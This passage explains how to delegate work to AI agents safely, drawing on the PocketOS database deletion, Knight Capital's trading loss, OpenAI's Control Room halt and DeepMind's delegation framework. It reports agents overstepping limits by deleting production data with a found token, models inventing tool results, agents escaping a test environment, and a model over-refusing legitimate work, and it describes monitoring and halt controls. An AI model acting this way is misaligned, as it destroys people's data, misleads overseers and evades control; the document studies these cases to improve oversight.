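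Permissions can also fail, usually because someone set them up wrongly. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, describe an October attack in which one of Railway's internal systems accepted a stolen credential meant for a different job. Testers can find such errors by trying a forbidden action and checking that the system blocks it. Instructions are still useful for choices that permissions can't express, such as which of two safe repairs to try first.

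### A delay that makes deletion reversible

Before the incident, when someone deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours and emailed a link to restore it. But deletion through the API, which programs use, was immediate and permanent.

Railway's staff already knew that this could hurt customers. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong volume through the API and lost a production database. An employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. People can make this mistake without an AI agent, and the fix protects them too.

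The 48-hour delay now covers deletions through the API, and Railway also delays deleting the backups. The customer can undo a deletion during the delay by following a link, so an owner can reasonably let an agent delete unused test volumes without asking each time. The agent can still cause an outage, because software that depends on a deleted volume is likely to fail until someone restores the volume.

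A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. Crane noticed within minutes because his customers used the database constantly. A company might take months to notice that an archive of old invoices was missing. If an agent deletes the archive on a Friday evening, the deletion becomes final on Sunday evening, perhaps before anyone has read the email. The owner should direct such warnings to an address that somebody checks at weekends.

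Even with the fix, wiping a volume, which erases its contents but keeps the volume, can still cause permanent data loss. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after replacing a production volume by mistake, and was told that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped it. An agent trying to clear a fault might choose either command, so making deletion reversible doesn't make it safe to delegate both.

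A poorly worded message can undermine the delay before deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reports being told that a volume had been "deleted", seeing it still listed, and trying several more times to remove it. These attempts were pointless because the volume was already waiting for deletion. An agent could make the same error and move on to a more drastic command. meirelon suggested telling users that the volume was queued for deletion and that Railway would keep it for 48 hours.

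The delay can also cause problems. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* describes a customer who couldn't reinstall a service because the old volume still counted towards their storage limit, and they had no way to delete it sooner. Some customers will want to skip the wait. If Railway allows this, it should require a form of approval that an agent can't give.

### When an agent should stop

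A stop condition needs something to detect it, and the agent is often a poor choice because it may be the thing that has gone wrong. The six common types fail in different ways:

| Stop when | Who or what detects it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The next step is outside the agent's scope | The system that receives the command | The token allows more than the task needs |
| The next step is irreversible | The system, using a list that the owner approves | The list leaves out a command, such as wiping a volume |
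| Access or information is missing | The login system for access, the agent for information | The agent finds another key or invents what it lacks |
| The same step keeps failing | Software that counts attempts | Small changes make each attempt look new |
| The run has used its time or budget | A clock or spending meter outside the agent | Serious damage can be fast and cheap |
| Instructions conflict | The agent, or a person who reviews them beforehand | The agent follows one and doesn't mention the other |

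The first condition that mattered at PocketOS was missing access. Coding agents often stop to ask for access they lack, but they can also hide the problem. Anthropic tested its models on 500 requests that needed a tool they didn't have, such as one for reading a file. Earlier models often invented a result as if the tool had worked, while Mythos Preview consistently reported that the tool was missing. The owner should therefore check the tool's own log for evidence that the work was done.

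When Railway's API denies permission, its reply can carry the status code that normally means success, with the error further down. A program that counts failures by reading only that code would record the refusal as a completed step. Automatic retries can make the same change twice, so Railway advises programs to repeat a command that changes something only after a network error, or after certain server errors where no response arrived.

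A limit on time or spending wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because a single command did the damage in nine seconds. Such limits are better at stopping slow waste, such as when an agent spends all night trying to repair a test that is itself wrong.

Conflicting instructions are the hardest to detect automatically. Suppose an engineer tells the agent to get staging working by five o'clock, but the project rules forbid changing credentials. If the credentials are causing the failure, the agent can't follow both instructions. The owner can settle many such conflicts in advance by specifying that restrictions always take priority over deadlines.

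The owner must also decide what the agent does after it stops. Abdelwahab observes that a person who realises they have made a mistake will ask for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and can make things worse. A stopped agent should therefore not start a clean-up. However, stopping in the middle of a step can also cause damage. If an agent halts halfway through moving customer records to a new table, some records may be in neither place. Engineers should group such changes so that the database either completes them all or cancels them all. Halting a whole system of connected programs is even harder.

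### The cost of stopping too often

Stop conditions interrupt safe work as well as dangerous work. Suppose one task in 1,000 includes a dangerous step, and a stop condition always catches it but also halts 5% of safe tasks. Engineers would then handle about 50 needless stops for each useful one, which would take more than eight hours at ten minutes per stop. That time is worth spending to save a production database, but not to save a test file that someone can recreate in a minute.

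After so many false alarms, the engineers might also start dismissing stops without reading them, as people do with frequent approval prompts.

A company that responds to the PocketOS incident by telling its agent to stop whenever it is unsure may get many refusals of legitimate requests. When Anthropic examined the conversations in which Mythos Preview had scored worst against Anthropic's written principles for its models, the more common problem was too much caution. For example, the model refused to write marketing copy for a legitimate financial product. It usually kept refusing even after the user explained the context.

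It is better to remove the reasons for stopping. If an agent often halts because its staging password has expired, the company should fix how it renews passwords. Tight permissions also help, because an agent that can't reach production needs fewer warnings about it. When an agent does have to stop, it can often continue with other parts of the task while it waits. The owner can review the stops each month and narrow any stopping condition where a person almost always tells the agent to carry on.

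### The PocketOS task as a one-page delegation

Crane said only that the original task was routine. On the page below, the agent's assumed task is to test a new booking form in staging.

| Item | What PocketOS could have written |
|---|---|
| Task | Test the new booking form in staging and fix any errors. The task is complete when every booking test passes. |
| Owner | The lead engineer, by name and phone number. She can cancel the agent's token, restore the database and contact Railway. A named deputy covers nights and weekends. |
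| Scope | The agent may edit the booking form's code, run tests and restart the staging software. It works on a separate machine with a token for staging only. It has no access to production, other projects or stored passwords. |
| Stop conditions | A rejected login or missing credential. Any need to delete or wipe storage. Three failed attempts to fix the same test. Ninety minutes or $20 spent. Any need to work outside the scope. Conflicting instructions. |
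| After stopping | Leave everything else unchanged. Report the exact error, what the agent tried and what it needs. |
| Check on completion | An engineer runs the tests, makes a booking by hand in staging and reads the code changes. She compares Railway's list of volumes with one saved before the run, and checks that recent production reservations are still there. |
| Recovery | PocketOS exports the production database every night to storage outside Railway that the agent can't reach. |
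| Expiry | The token stops working when the engineer accepts the result, or after two days. |

Under these terms, the agent stops when it hits the credential mismatch, and an engineer spends a few minutes correcting the login. The limits on the machine and the token still work if the agent ignores its written instructions. It finds no other token on its machine, and Railway's system rejects any attempt to delete the production volume with the agent's own token.

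Some of the page does rely on the agent. Railway's guide describes no limit on what a staging token can do within staging, so the agent might still be able to delete the staging volume. PocketOS could accept that risk if the volume held only invented bookings that an engineer could recreate. If developers had copied real customer records into staging, the company would need to protect that volume too.

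The owner should test the page before the first run. She can create an empty volume in production and try to delete it with the agent's token. If the deletion works, the token is too broad and the agent shouldn't start. She should also practise restoring the database. Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends recording how long the restore takes and how old the copy is. With a nightly export, PocketOS could still lose almost a day of reservations. If that is too much for a business whose customers collect cars every morning, it needs more frequent copies before an agent does any work that could affect the live data.

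## Knight Capital's trading loss and the missing stop procedure

On 1 August 2012, a system at the US stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The system handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, but Knight had no written procedure for deciding when to stop it.

Knight's system was conventional automation that followed fixed code, not an AI agent. The case is still relevant to delegation because Knight let the system trade with the firm's money without anyone approving individual orders. Under that arrangement, someone has to notice a fault and know when to stop the system, whether the fault comes from old code or a model's bad decision.

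### One server in eight

The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. In July 2012 Knight was preparing the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Programmers also reused Power Peg's *flag*, a yes-or-no marker on an order, so the flag would start Power Peg on any server that didn't have the new code.

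From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

Power Peg no longer worked properly either. It had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. So when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders even after customers' orders were complete. Another part of Knight's software detected that they were complete, but it had no way to send that information to the router.

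The router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some other investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have.

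### Ninety-seven emails without an owner

From 8:01 that morning, some pre-market orders triggered automatic emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's software had sent 97 of these emails to a group of employees by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them as they arrived, and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the loss if it had made the emails part of its monitoring.

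Sending a warning to a group lets each member assume that someone else is dealing with it. Knight needed one person on duty to receive the emails, and a deadline after which an unanswered warning went to someone more senior. The person on duty also needed to know what the message meant, because "Power Peg disabled" sounds almost reassuring to anyone who doesn't know that the function should no longer exist. Even a named recipient may stop reading if the inbox fills with harmless messages every morning.

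After the market opened, senior staff noticed a problem. A large volume of shares was building up in an account that Knight used for trades its software couldn't match to a customer's order. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit for each account, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held shares from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones came from.

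The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the router would have passed the limit in roughly the first second. That was too fast for anyone watching a screen, but an automatic block could have reacted in time. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

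Knight also had no procedure to guide staff during a serious fault. It relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. The SEC found that the team needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, an engineer who wanted to disconnect the router would have had to take personal responsibility for interrupting customers' trades because of a fault nobody yet understood.

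### The repair that spread the fault

One of the team's attempted repairs made the loss worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders with the reused flag kept arriving and now started Power Peg on those servers too.

Removing the latest change is a common first response to a software fault, and it often works. It failed here because the team didn't know that the fault came from the one server without the change. Comparing the code on all eight servers would have shown the difference, but it would have taken time, and Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

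Halting a system safely requires less information than repairing it. An engineer had to know which code each server was running and what the flag did there to repair the router safely, but only had to know that the router was sending far more orders than it needed to fill customers' orders to justify disconnecting it. A firm can therefore let many people halt a system but only a few change it, and have them make the change after the halt. The same applies when an AI agent attempts the repair, as one did at PocketOS.

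A needless halt would also have done harm, because customers' orders would have gone unfilled. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, although only part of that went through this router. Even a long interruption would have cost far less than the trading loss, but the staff didn't know that at 9:35. This is the best reason to set the threshold for a halt in advance. For example, Knight could have told its engineers to disconnect the router whenever it bought or sold more than twice as many shares as customers had ordered, and to look for the cause afterwards.

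### What the market access rule requires

Knight was already under a legal duty to control this kind of risk. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. It requires any broker with direct access to an exchange to manage the risks of that access. A duty that general is easy to accept and hard to act on, so the rule adds specific requirements:

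| General duty | Specific requirement | Owner or stop it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Don't risk more than the firm can afford | Block orders that would exceed credit or capital limits set in advance | A stop before the order leaves |
| Don't send mistaken orders | Block orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates | A stop before the order leaves |
| Take responsibility for the controls | Keep them under the broker's direct and exclusive control | The broker is the owner, even when a customer sends the order |
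| Keep the controls effective | Review them at least once a year and have the chief executive certify that they comply | The chief executive is the owner |

The first two requirements apply before the trade because a trade is hard to undo. Knight checked orders before they reached the router but had no adequate check on the orders the router sent out. The router's one relevant control, a price cap, didn't cover orders that customers had sent before the market opened for the opening auction, which included the 212 orders. The best place for a limit is the last point before an action takes effect, because a limit there also catches errors from every earlier step.

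The requirement for direct and exclusive control addresses the practice of some brokers who had let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name and relied on the customers to check themselves. Under the rule, a broker can buy its checking software from another company, but it must set the limits and make any changes itself. This requirement wasn't at issue in Knight's case, since the firm ran its own router, but it is a useful standard for companies that use AI agents. A company that relies on its supplier's built-in safety check and can't see or adjust its settings doesn't control the limit on its own agent.

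The yearly certification gives the chief executive a personal reason to ask whether the controls work, but at Knight it had become a formality. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, instead of one that its controls did comply. He hadn't noticed the difference, and the eight senior employees who had given him statements with a similar error apparently hadn't either.

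Better wording in the certificate would probably not have prevented the loss, because the reviews behind the signature were weak. Knight's compliance department had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Their written description was still missing important systems when the chief executive signed the certificate, and he knew that revisions were pending. A certificate is useful only if the signer is willing to withhold his signature, and he could have done so until the description was complete.

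Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only "the exact problem at hand" from happening again.

SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the error had cost the firm. Evidently, neither fear of a large loss nor a rule that had been in force for a year was enough to make Knight build the controls.

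The rule's specific requirements cover blocking a bad order but not when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC treated Knight's lack of a procedure for this as a breach of the general duty to manage risk, so brokers learned from the Knight case that they needed one.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In November 2026, OpenAI described a way to halt a whole system of AI models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out several layers of protection for training and using its most capable models, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. One of these protections is a central service called Control Room, which, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

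*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains the mechanism. Control Room gives each research job an identification number. Whenever the job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks whether that number is still authorised. After a stop order, the check fails and the model produces nothing more for that job. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

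The halt doesn't depend on the job's own code, which researchers write and often change. This is sensible for any automated system, but especially for AI agents, because an agent pursuing a goal may look for a way around an obstacle, whereas Knight's router could not resist being disconnected. OpenAI's own agents got around one in July 2026, when they left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that OpenAI continually searches for models running without the Control Room check, in case someone has disabled it.

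If Control Room breaks down, the models refuse every request until it is working again, which engineers call *failing closed*. At Knight, by contrast, orders continued while the monitoring screen fell behind. Failing closed suits research, where an unnecessary halt mostly wastes time and computing power. It would be a poor choice for a system whose sudden absence could hurt someone, such as one that monitors hospital patients.

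### Who gives the order, and how soon

The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order to stop. Detecting a problem and deciding what to do come before that and can take much longer. In September 2026, a model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Someone ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

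Unlike Knight's emails, this alert reached someone who read it. But like Knight's engineers, that person still had to decide whether the situation called for a stop, and a faster switch wouldn't have helped with that decision.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, gives a partial answer. When OpenAI's monitoring software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a better rule than asking people to stop when they are sure something is wrong, because doubt leads to a halt instead of further delay. Knight's team spent its 45 minutes in that kind of doubt. The September run shows that staff also have to recognise which alerts the rule covers,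 and that one person has to make the decision when three teams receive the same alert.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that either a person or a monitoring system can tell Control Room to stop a job. An automatic order removes the delay of waiting for a person to decide, but it causes some false alarms. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used the halt or how many stops were mistaken. The people who order a halt should include some with no stake in the job, because a researcher whose experiment has run for a week has a reason to hope that the alert is false.

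Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the system can do in that time. At Knight's average rate, the router would have made about 52,000 more trades and added some $86 million to its unwanted positions. Those are small fractions of the actual totals, but they would still amount to a serious accident. A system that can do so much harm in half a minute needs limits that apply before each action, with a halt only as a backup.

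### What a halt leaves behind

Stopping the router didn't undo the trades Knight had already made. The firm still had to close billions of dollars of positions, and it realised the loss in doing so. A halt procedure therefore has to include who will deal with whatever the system has left unfinished.

According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI's halt stops a job from getting more output from the model but leaves the job's own code running. This can preserve evidence of what went wrong. However, if the model has already started a program that copies files, that program may be able to finish without further output. Someone has to check for such programs and stop them separately.

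Restarting calls for more care than halting, because the fault may still be there. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its most capable models on research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then examined the jobs one by one. Some resumed under new controls, and others needed further changes first. Its response in September was broader, stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

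OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during that pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Committees are good at examining evidence, but one named person should still give permission to restart, so that no one resumes a job thinking another team has cleared it.

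The online shop's stop procedure could fit on a card. If the day's refunds exceed the value of the goods the carrier has scanned as returned, the payment system rejects all further refunds from agents. Any employee can also trigger this block by hand, without first explaining the fault. An employee then lists the refunds the agents requested but the bank hasn't confirmed, so nobody pays them twice. Only the head of customer service or her deputy can lift the block, and only after finding the cause and testing the correction on a few refunds.

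The shop should rehearse this on a quiet day by sending a false alert and timing the response from the moment the alert is sent, so that the result includes the minutes people spend deciding whether they are allowed to stop the system.

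## Google DeepMind's delegation framework and the verified handoff

At the online shop, the employee who takes over after a halt gets a list of unconfirmed refunds. To finish the job, she needs permission to cancel payments and a clear duty to deal with the refunds. She also needs to know who must explain any money already lost.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that every delegation should settle these matters. The paper, published in February 2026 by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets out a framework in which delegating a task also means transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, within clear limits. The framework is meant for a future in which agents hire other agents, and sometimes people, to do parts of a job. The paper reports no experiments with the framework, so the case for it depends on its reasoning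 and on evidence from elsewhere.

### Authority, responsibility and accountability

*Authority* is the power to act, such as permission to pay a refund. *Responsibility* is the duty to do the task properly. *Accountability* is the obligation to explain the result and accept the consequences. Problems arise when someone delegates one of these without the others.

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had authority without responsibility. A token it found let it delete production storage, although nobody had given it that job. Knight Capital's engineers, by contrast, had to fix the router but had no clear authority to disconnect it. Holding people accountable without giving them authority creates what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, in which a person takes the blame for a system they couldn't control. The shop would create one if it made a clerk answer for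 the refund agent but gave her no way to pause it.

An AI agent can receive authority and a duty, but it is harder to see how it could be accountable. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent put down a deposit before starting, forfeit it if the work fails, and carry a public record of its performance. This might influence an agent that seeks future work. But the deposit would come from the company or person behind the agent, and only they can compensate a customer. In practice, then, accountability passes between people and companies, even when agents do all the work in between. This doesn't settle which of them is legally liable.

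### When to delegate, supervise or keep the work

The framework describes a task by eleven features, including its complexity, its cost, how much harm a failure would do and how much success depends on taste. Two of these features, reversibility and *verifiability* (how easily and cheaply someone can check the outcome), are especially useful for choosing a form of oversight.

Verifiability determines how much the delegator has to trust the agent. If software can check a mathematical proof, it doesn't matter who wrote it, because an invalid one will fail the check. Open-ended research has no such test, so it needs a trusted worker or expensive review. Reversibility determines when the check has to happen, because an irreversible action has to be checked before the agent takes it.

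A simple rule follows from these two features, though Tomašev and colleagues don't sort tasks this way. Under this rule, people delegate work that someone can both check and undo, supervise work that has only one of these properties, and keep work that has neither.

| Task at the shop | Can someone check it? | Can someone undo it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the day's refunds with the carrier's scans | Yes, against both sets of records | Yes, it moves no money | Delegate |
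| Pay a supplier's $6,000 invoice | Yes, against the order and the delivery note | Rarely, once the bank has sent the money | Supervise, with approval before payment |
| Rewrite the returns page on the website | Only by judging its tone and clarity | Mostly, by restoring the old page | Supervise, with a person editing each draft |
| Decide whether to accuse a regular customer of fraud | Often not, because the evidence is ambiguous | No, the customer will remember it | Keep |

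To apply the rule, the shop has to consider an action's effects as well as the record it changes, because restoring the old returns page doesn't cancel a promise that customers relied on while the new page was up. Even an easily checked and reversible task may deserve supervision if a mistake could do a lot of harm in the day before anyone finds it.

A task that looks unsuitable for delegation may contain parts that are suitable. Tomašev and colleagues describe *contract-first decomposition*, in which the delegator hands over a piece of work only if there is a precise way to verify it, and divides it again if it is too subjective or expensive to check. In the fraud case, an agent could list the customer's purchases and returns for an employee to check against the shop's records, but the employee would still decide what the pattern means.

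The framework lets short, low-stakes tasks with predictable outcomes skip this preparation, because negotiating terms and arranging checks would take more effort than the tasks are worth. Looking up a delivery date is one example.

### Watching the work and confirming the result

Under the framework, the delegator and the agent agree on monitoring before work starts, including how often the agent reports and who can inspect its data. Monitoring can cover only the outcome or the process as well, and Tomašev and colleagues consider process monitoring essential for long or critical tasks.

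A supervisor can also monitor an agent directly, by asking it for its status, or indirectly, by checking what has changed around it, such as the entries in a payment system. Tomašev and colleagues warn that indirect monitoring may be less precise, because the surroundings don't show everything the agent is doing. For a refund, though, the payment record is better evidence than the agent's report. The agent's written reasoning can't replace that record, because it may not match the process that produced the action.

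The framework allows less monitoring as an agent builds a good reputation. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. A thousand correct $20 refunds are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will handle a disputed $2,000 refund.

When the agent finishes, the delegator can inspect the result, pay an outside auditor to do so, ask for a cryptographic proof, or have several agents vote. A cryptographic proof can show that an agent ran a particular program correctly without revealing the customer data it used, but not that the program was the right one. For example, an agent could prove that it ran a refund program correctly even if the program applied last year's policy.

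The framework treats a task as successful unless the delegator disputes it within a set period. If someone finds an error after that, the agent loses reputation but may owe nothing. A company might tolerate this for a clumsy translation, but probably not for a missing archive it discovered months later.

The response to a failure during the task depends mainly on whether the work is reversible. The system can automatically pass reversible work to another agent, but if the work is irreversible and important, it must stop or call a person. Tomašev and colleagues also foresee that a task could bounce between agents barely able to do it, or that one failure could set off a wave of reassignments, so they suggest waiting periods and higher fees for frequent changes. For the shop, the greater danger is that the second agent doesn't know what the first has already paid.

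### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose the head of customer service gives a task to agent A, which passes part of it to agent B, which passes a smaller part to agent C. She can't reasonably check C's work, and may not know that C exists. Even A may not be able to see what C is doing, because A's arrangement is only with B.

The framework handles this link by link. B checks C's work and sends A a signed report with its own results. A then checks what B did and whether B properly checked C. Each party remains responsible for the work it subcontracts, so if C's mistake causes a loss, A holds B to account, and B seeks compensation from C.

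This keeps accountability from disappearing, but it relies heavily on B's check. A signature shows who sent a report and that nobody has altered it, but not that the contents are true. If C falsely reports that a jacket has come back and B signs without checking the carrier's scan, A receives a false report signed by both.

Tomašev and colleagues propose *liability firebreaks* to limit how far this can go. At each firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or halt and ask the person for new authority. The shop should prefer that the agent halt unless a company with enough money guarantees the agent's promise. Permissions should also shrink at each step. An agent that can read orders and pay refunds should give a delivery-checking agent access only to the tracking number it needs.

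The standards that agents use to work together don't yet support much of this. Tomašev and colleagues note that A2A, a standard for exchanging tasks between agents, doesn't require further verification once a task is marked as completed. Zhu and Cai also point out that a completed status doesn't establish that the outcome is what the delegator wanted. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each task a field that states the evidence required, such as a signed test log. An agent that couldn't supply the evidence would have to decline the task before starting.

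### How many agents one person can oversee

*Span of control* is a management term for the number of workers one manager can oversee effectively. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They give no number, because the limit depends on the type of task, the reliability of the agents and how much the organisation will pay to avoid mistakes.

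Suppose each refund agent sends an employee six cases an hour, and a proper review takes two minutes. Each agent takes up 12 minutes of her hour, so she can review cases from at most five agents. Four is more realistic, because cases arrive in bunches and she needs breaks. With ten agents, she has only one minute per case and may start approving cases without reading them properly.

If better agents each sent only one case an hour, the same calculation would allow 30. But it counts only her time, not her attention, so the shop should add agents gradually and measure how many errors she misses at each stage.

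The supply of capable supervisors is also limited. Junior employees often learn by doing the narrow, repetitive tasks that organisations hand to agents first. Tomašev and colleagues suggest deliberately giving juniors some of those tasks, at a level slightly beyond their current ability.

### Instructions that nobody questions

The *zone of indifference* is the range of instructions a worker carries out without scrutiny. For an AI agent, safety training and the developer's instructions set the boundary, and the agent tends to comply with anything inside it. In a chain of agents, a small misunderstanding can pass through many agents without breaking a rule.

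For example, suppose the head of customer service asks an agent to clear the backlog of complaints by Friday. The agent tells a second agent to close every case with no new messages for 14 days. The second agent tells a third to close those cases and send each customer a standard closing note. Every instruction is permissible, but some of the cases have no new messages because the customer is waiting for the shop to reply.

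Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when an instruction is allowed but ambiguous, and to question it or ask a person. They recognise that language models tend to agree with whoever instructs them, much as junior pilots and doctors may hesitate to correct a senior colleague, and that too many questions would cause approval fatigue. They propose adding friction only when the stakes or the level of uncertainty is high. This still relies on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, which a compulsory check at each handoff does not.

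### A verified handoff, step by step

Suppose the agent handling the $60 jacket refund stops because its payment request timed out, and an employee has to take over. A verified handoff would go like this:

1. The agent sets out the state of the work. The carrier has scanned the return and the agent has requested the refund, but nobody has confirmed the payment.
2. It supplies evidence by giving the order number, the carrier's scan and the payment reference, so the employee can look up each fact at its source.
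3. It lists the open risks. The payment may have gone through despite the timeout, and the customer has also asked her bank to reverse the purchase, so the shop could pay twice.
4. The employee checks the payment and the bank dispute herself. She then writes down what she believes has happened and what she will do next.
5. She accepts or refuses the handoff. If the records match, the case becomes hers at a recorded time and the agent loses its permission to act on it. If they don't match, she returns the case with a reason.

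The recorded time lets everyone see who may act. Without it, the agent and the employee might both pay the customer, or each might leave it to the other. A handoff that nobody accepts within an hour should go to the head of customer service, who owns the refund process. Employees also need to be able to refuse a handoff without justifying the delay to an impatient manager.

The framework's demands for evidence and verification cover much of this routine, but the best evidence that structured handoffs reduce errors comes from hospitals.

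### What happened when hospitals structured their handoffs

Hospital doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift, and a missing detail can cause serious harm. I-PASS is a routine for these handovers. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats back the main points.

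In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) report introducing I-PASS for trainee doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They measured errors across 10,740 admissions, during six months before the change and six months afterwards at the same time of year.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
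|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm that better care could have prevented | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Diagnostic errors fell by more than a third, but medication errors, the largest group, didn't fall significantly. The spoken handoffs took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

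The study had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old routine, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. Non-preventable harm changed little, which is some evidence that the later patients weren't simply less ill. The doctors who classified the incidents also didn't know which period each came from, although the nurses who collected the data did. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. I-PASS also came with workshops, practice sessions and feedback from senior doctors, so the researchers couldn't tell how much repeating information back contributed.

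Later results are mixed. A follow-up in 32 hospitals found that major harmful events linked to handoffs fell by 47%, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). Boston Children's Hospital's *I-PASS this patient to you* says the group included adult and community hospitals, so the benefit seems to extend beyond children's wards. But the 47% figure comes from trainees' own reports, and only 59% of trainees responded to the survey.

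*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that written handoffs were still better after 18 months but readmissions hadn't changed significantly. Readmissions have many causes, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

The lessons from the hospital studies transfer best to handoffs that a person receives. A fixed order makes omissions easier to spot, and a receiver who has to respond can't just skim. The lessons transfer less well to handoffs between two agents. A routine helps tired doctors remember things, but an agent may fill in every field and still get one wrong. Repeating a message back only tests whether the receiver understood it, and an agent can accurately repeat a false statement. Agents therefore need to check the facts in separate records, and the hospital studies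 can't show how many errors that would prevent.

### How errors build up over five handoffs

Suppose a task passes through five handoffs, and each is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so almost a quarter of tasks contain at least one error.

If the receivers' checks catch and fix 80% of the errors, the error rate per handoff falls from 5% to 1%. The chance that all five handoffs are right then rises to 0.99⁵, or 95%.

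The calculation assumes that errors at different handoffs are independent. If errors tend to occur together, fewer tasks will contain errors, but those that do will contain more of them. In the extreme case, where any misunderstanding ruins all five handoffs, 95% of tasks succeed even without checks.

It also assumes that the checks work equally well on every error, which is the more dangerous assumption. If the sender and the receiver both misread the returns policy, the receiver will approve the sender's mistake. The table shows what happens when checks catch none of these shared errors and 80% of the rest.

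| Share of errors the checker would also make | Errors caught | Each handoff right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 95% |
| Half | 40% | 97% | 86% |
| All | 0% | 95% | 77% |

AI systems do share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten AI judges, which are models that assess other systems' work. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges would provide as much information by dividing the number of judges, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1) × the correlation. For these ten judges, it gives 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5.

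*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a worse result. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, that would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole test.

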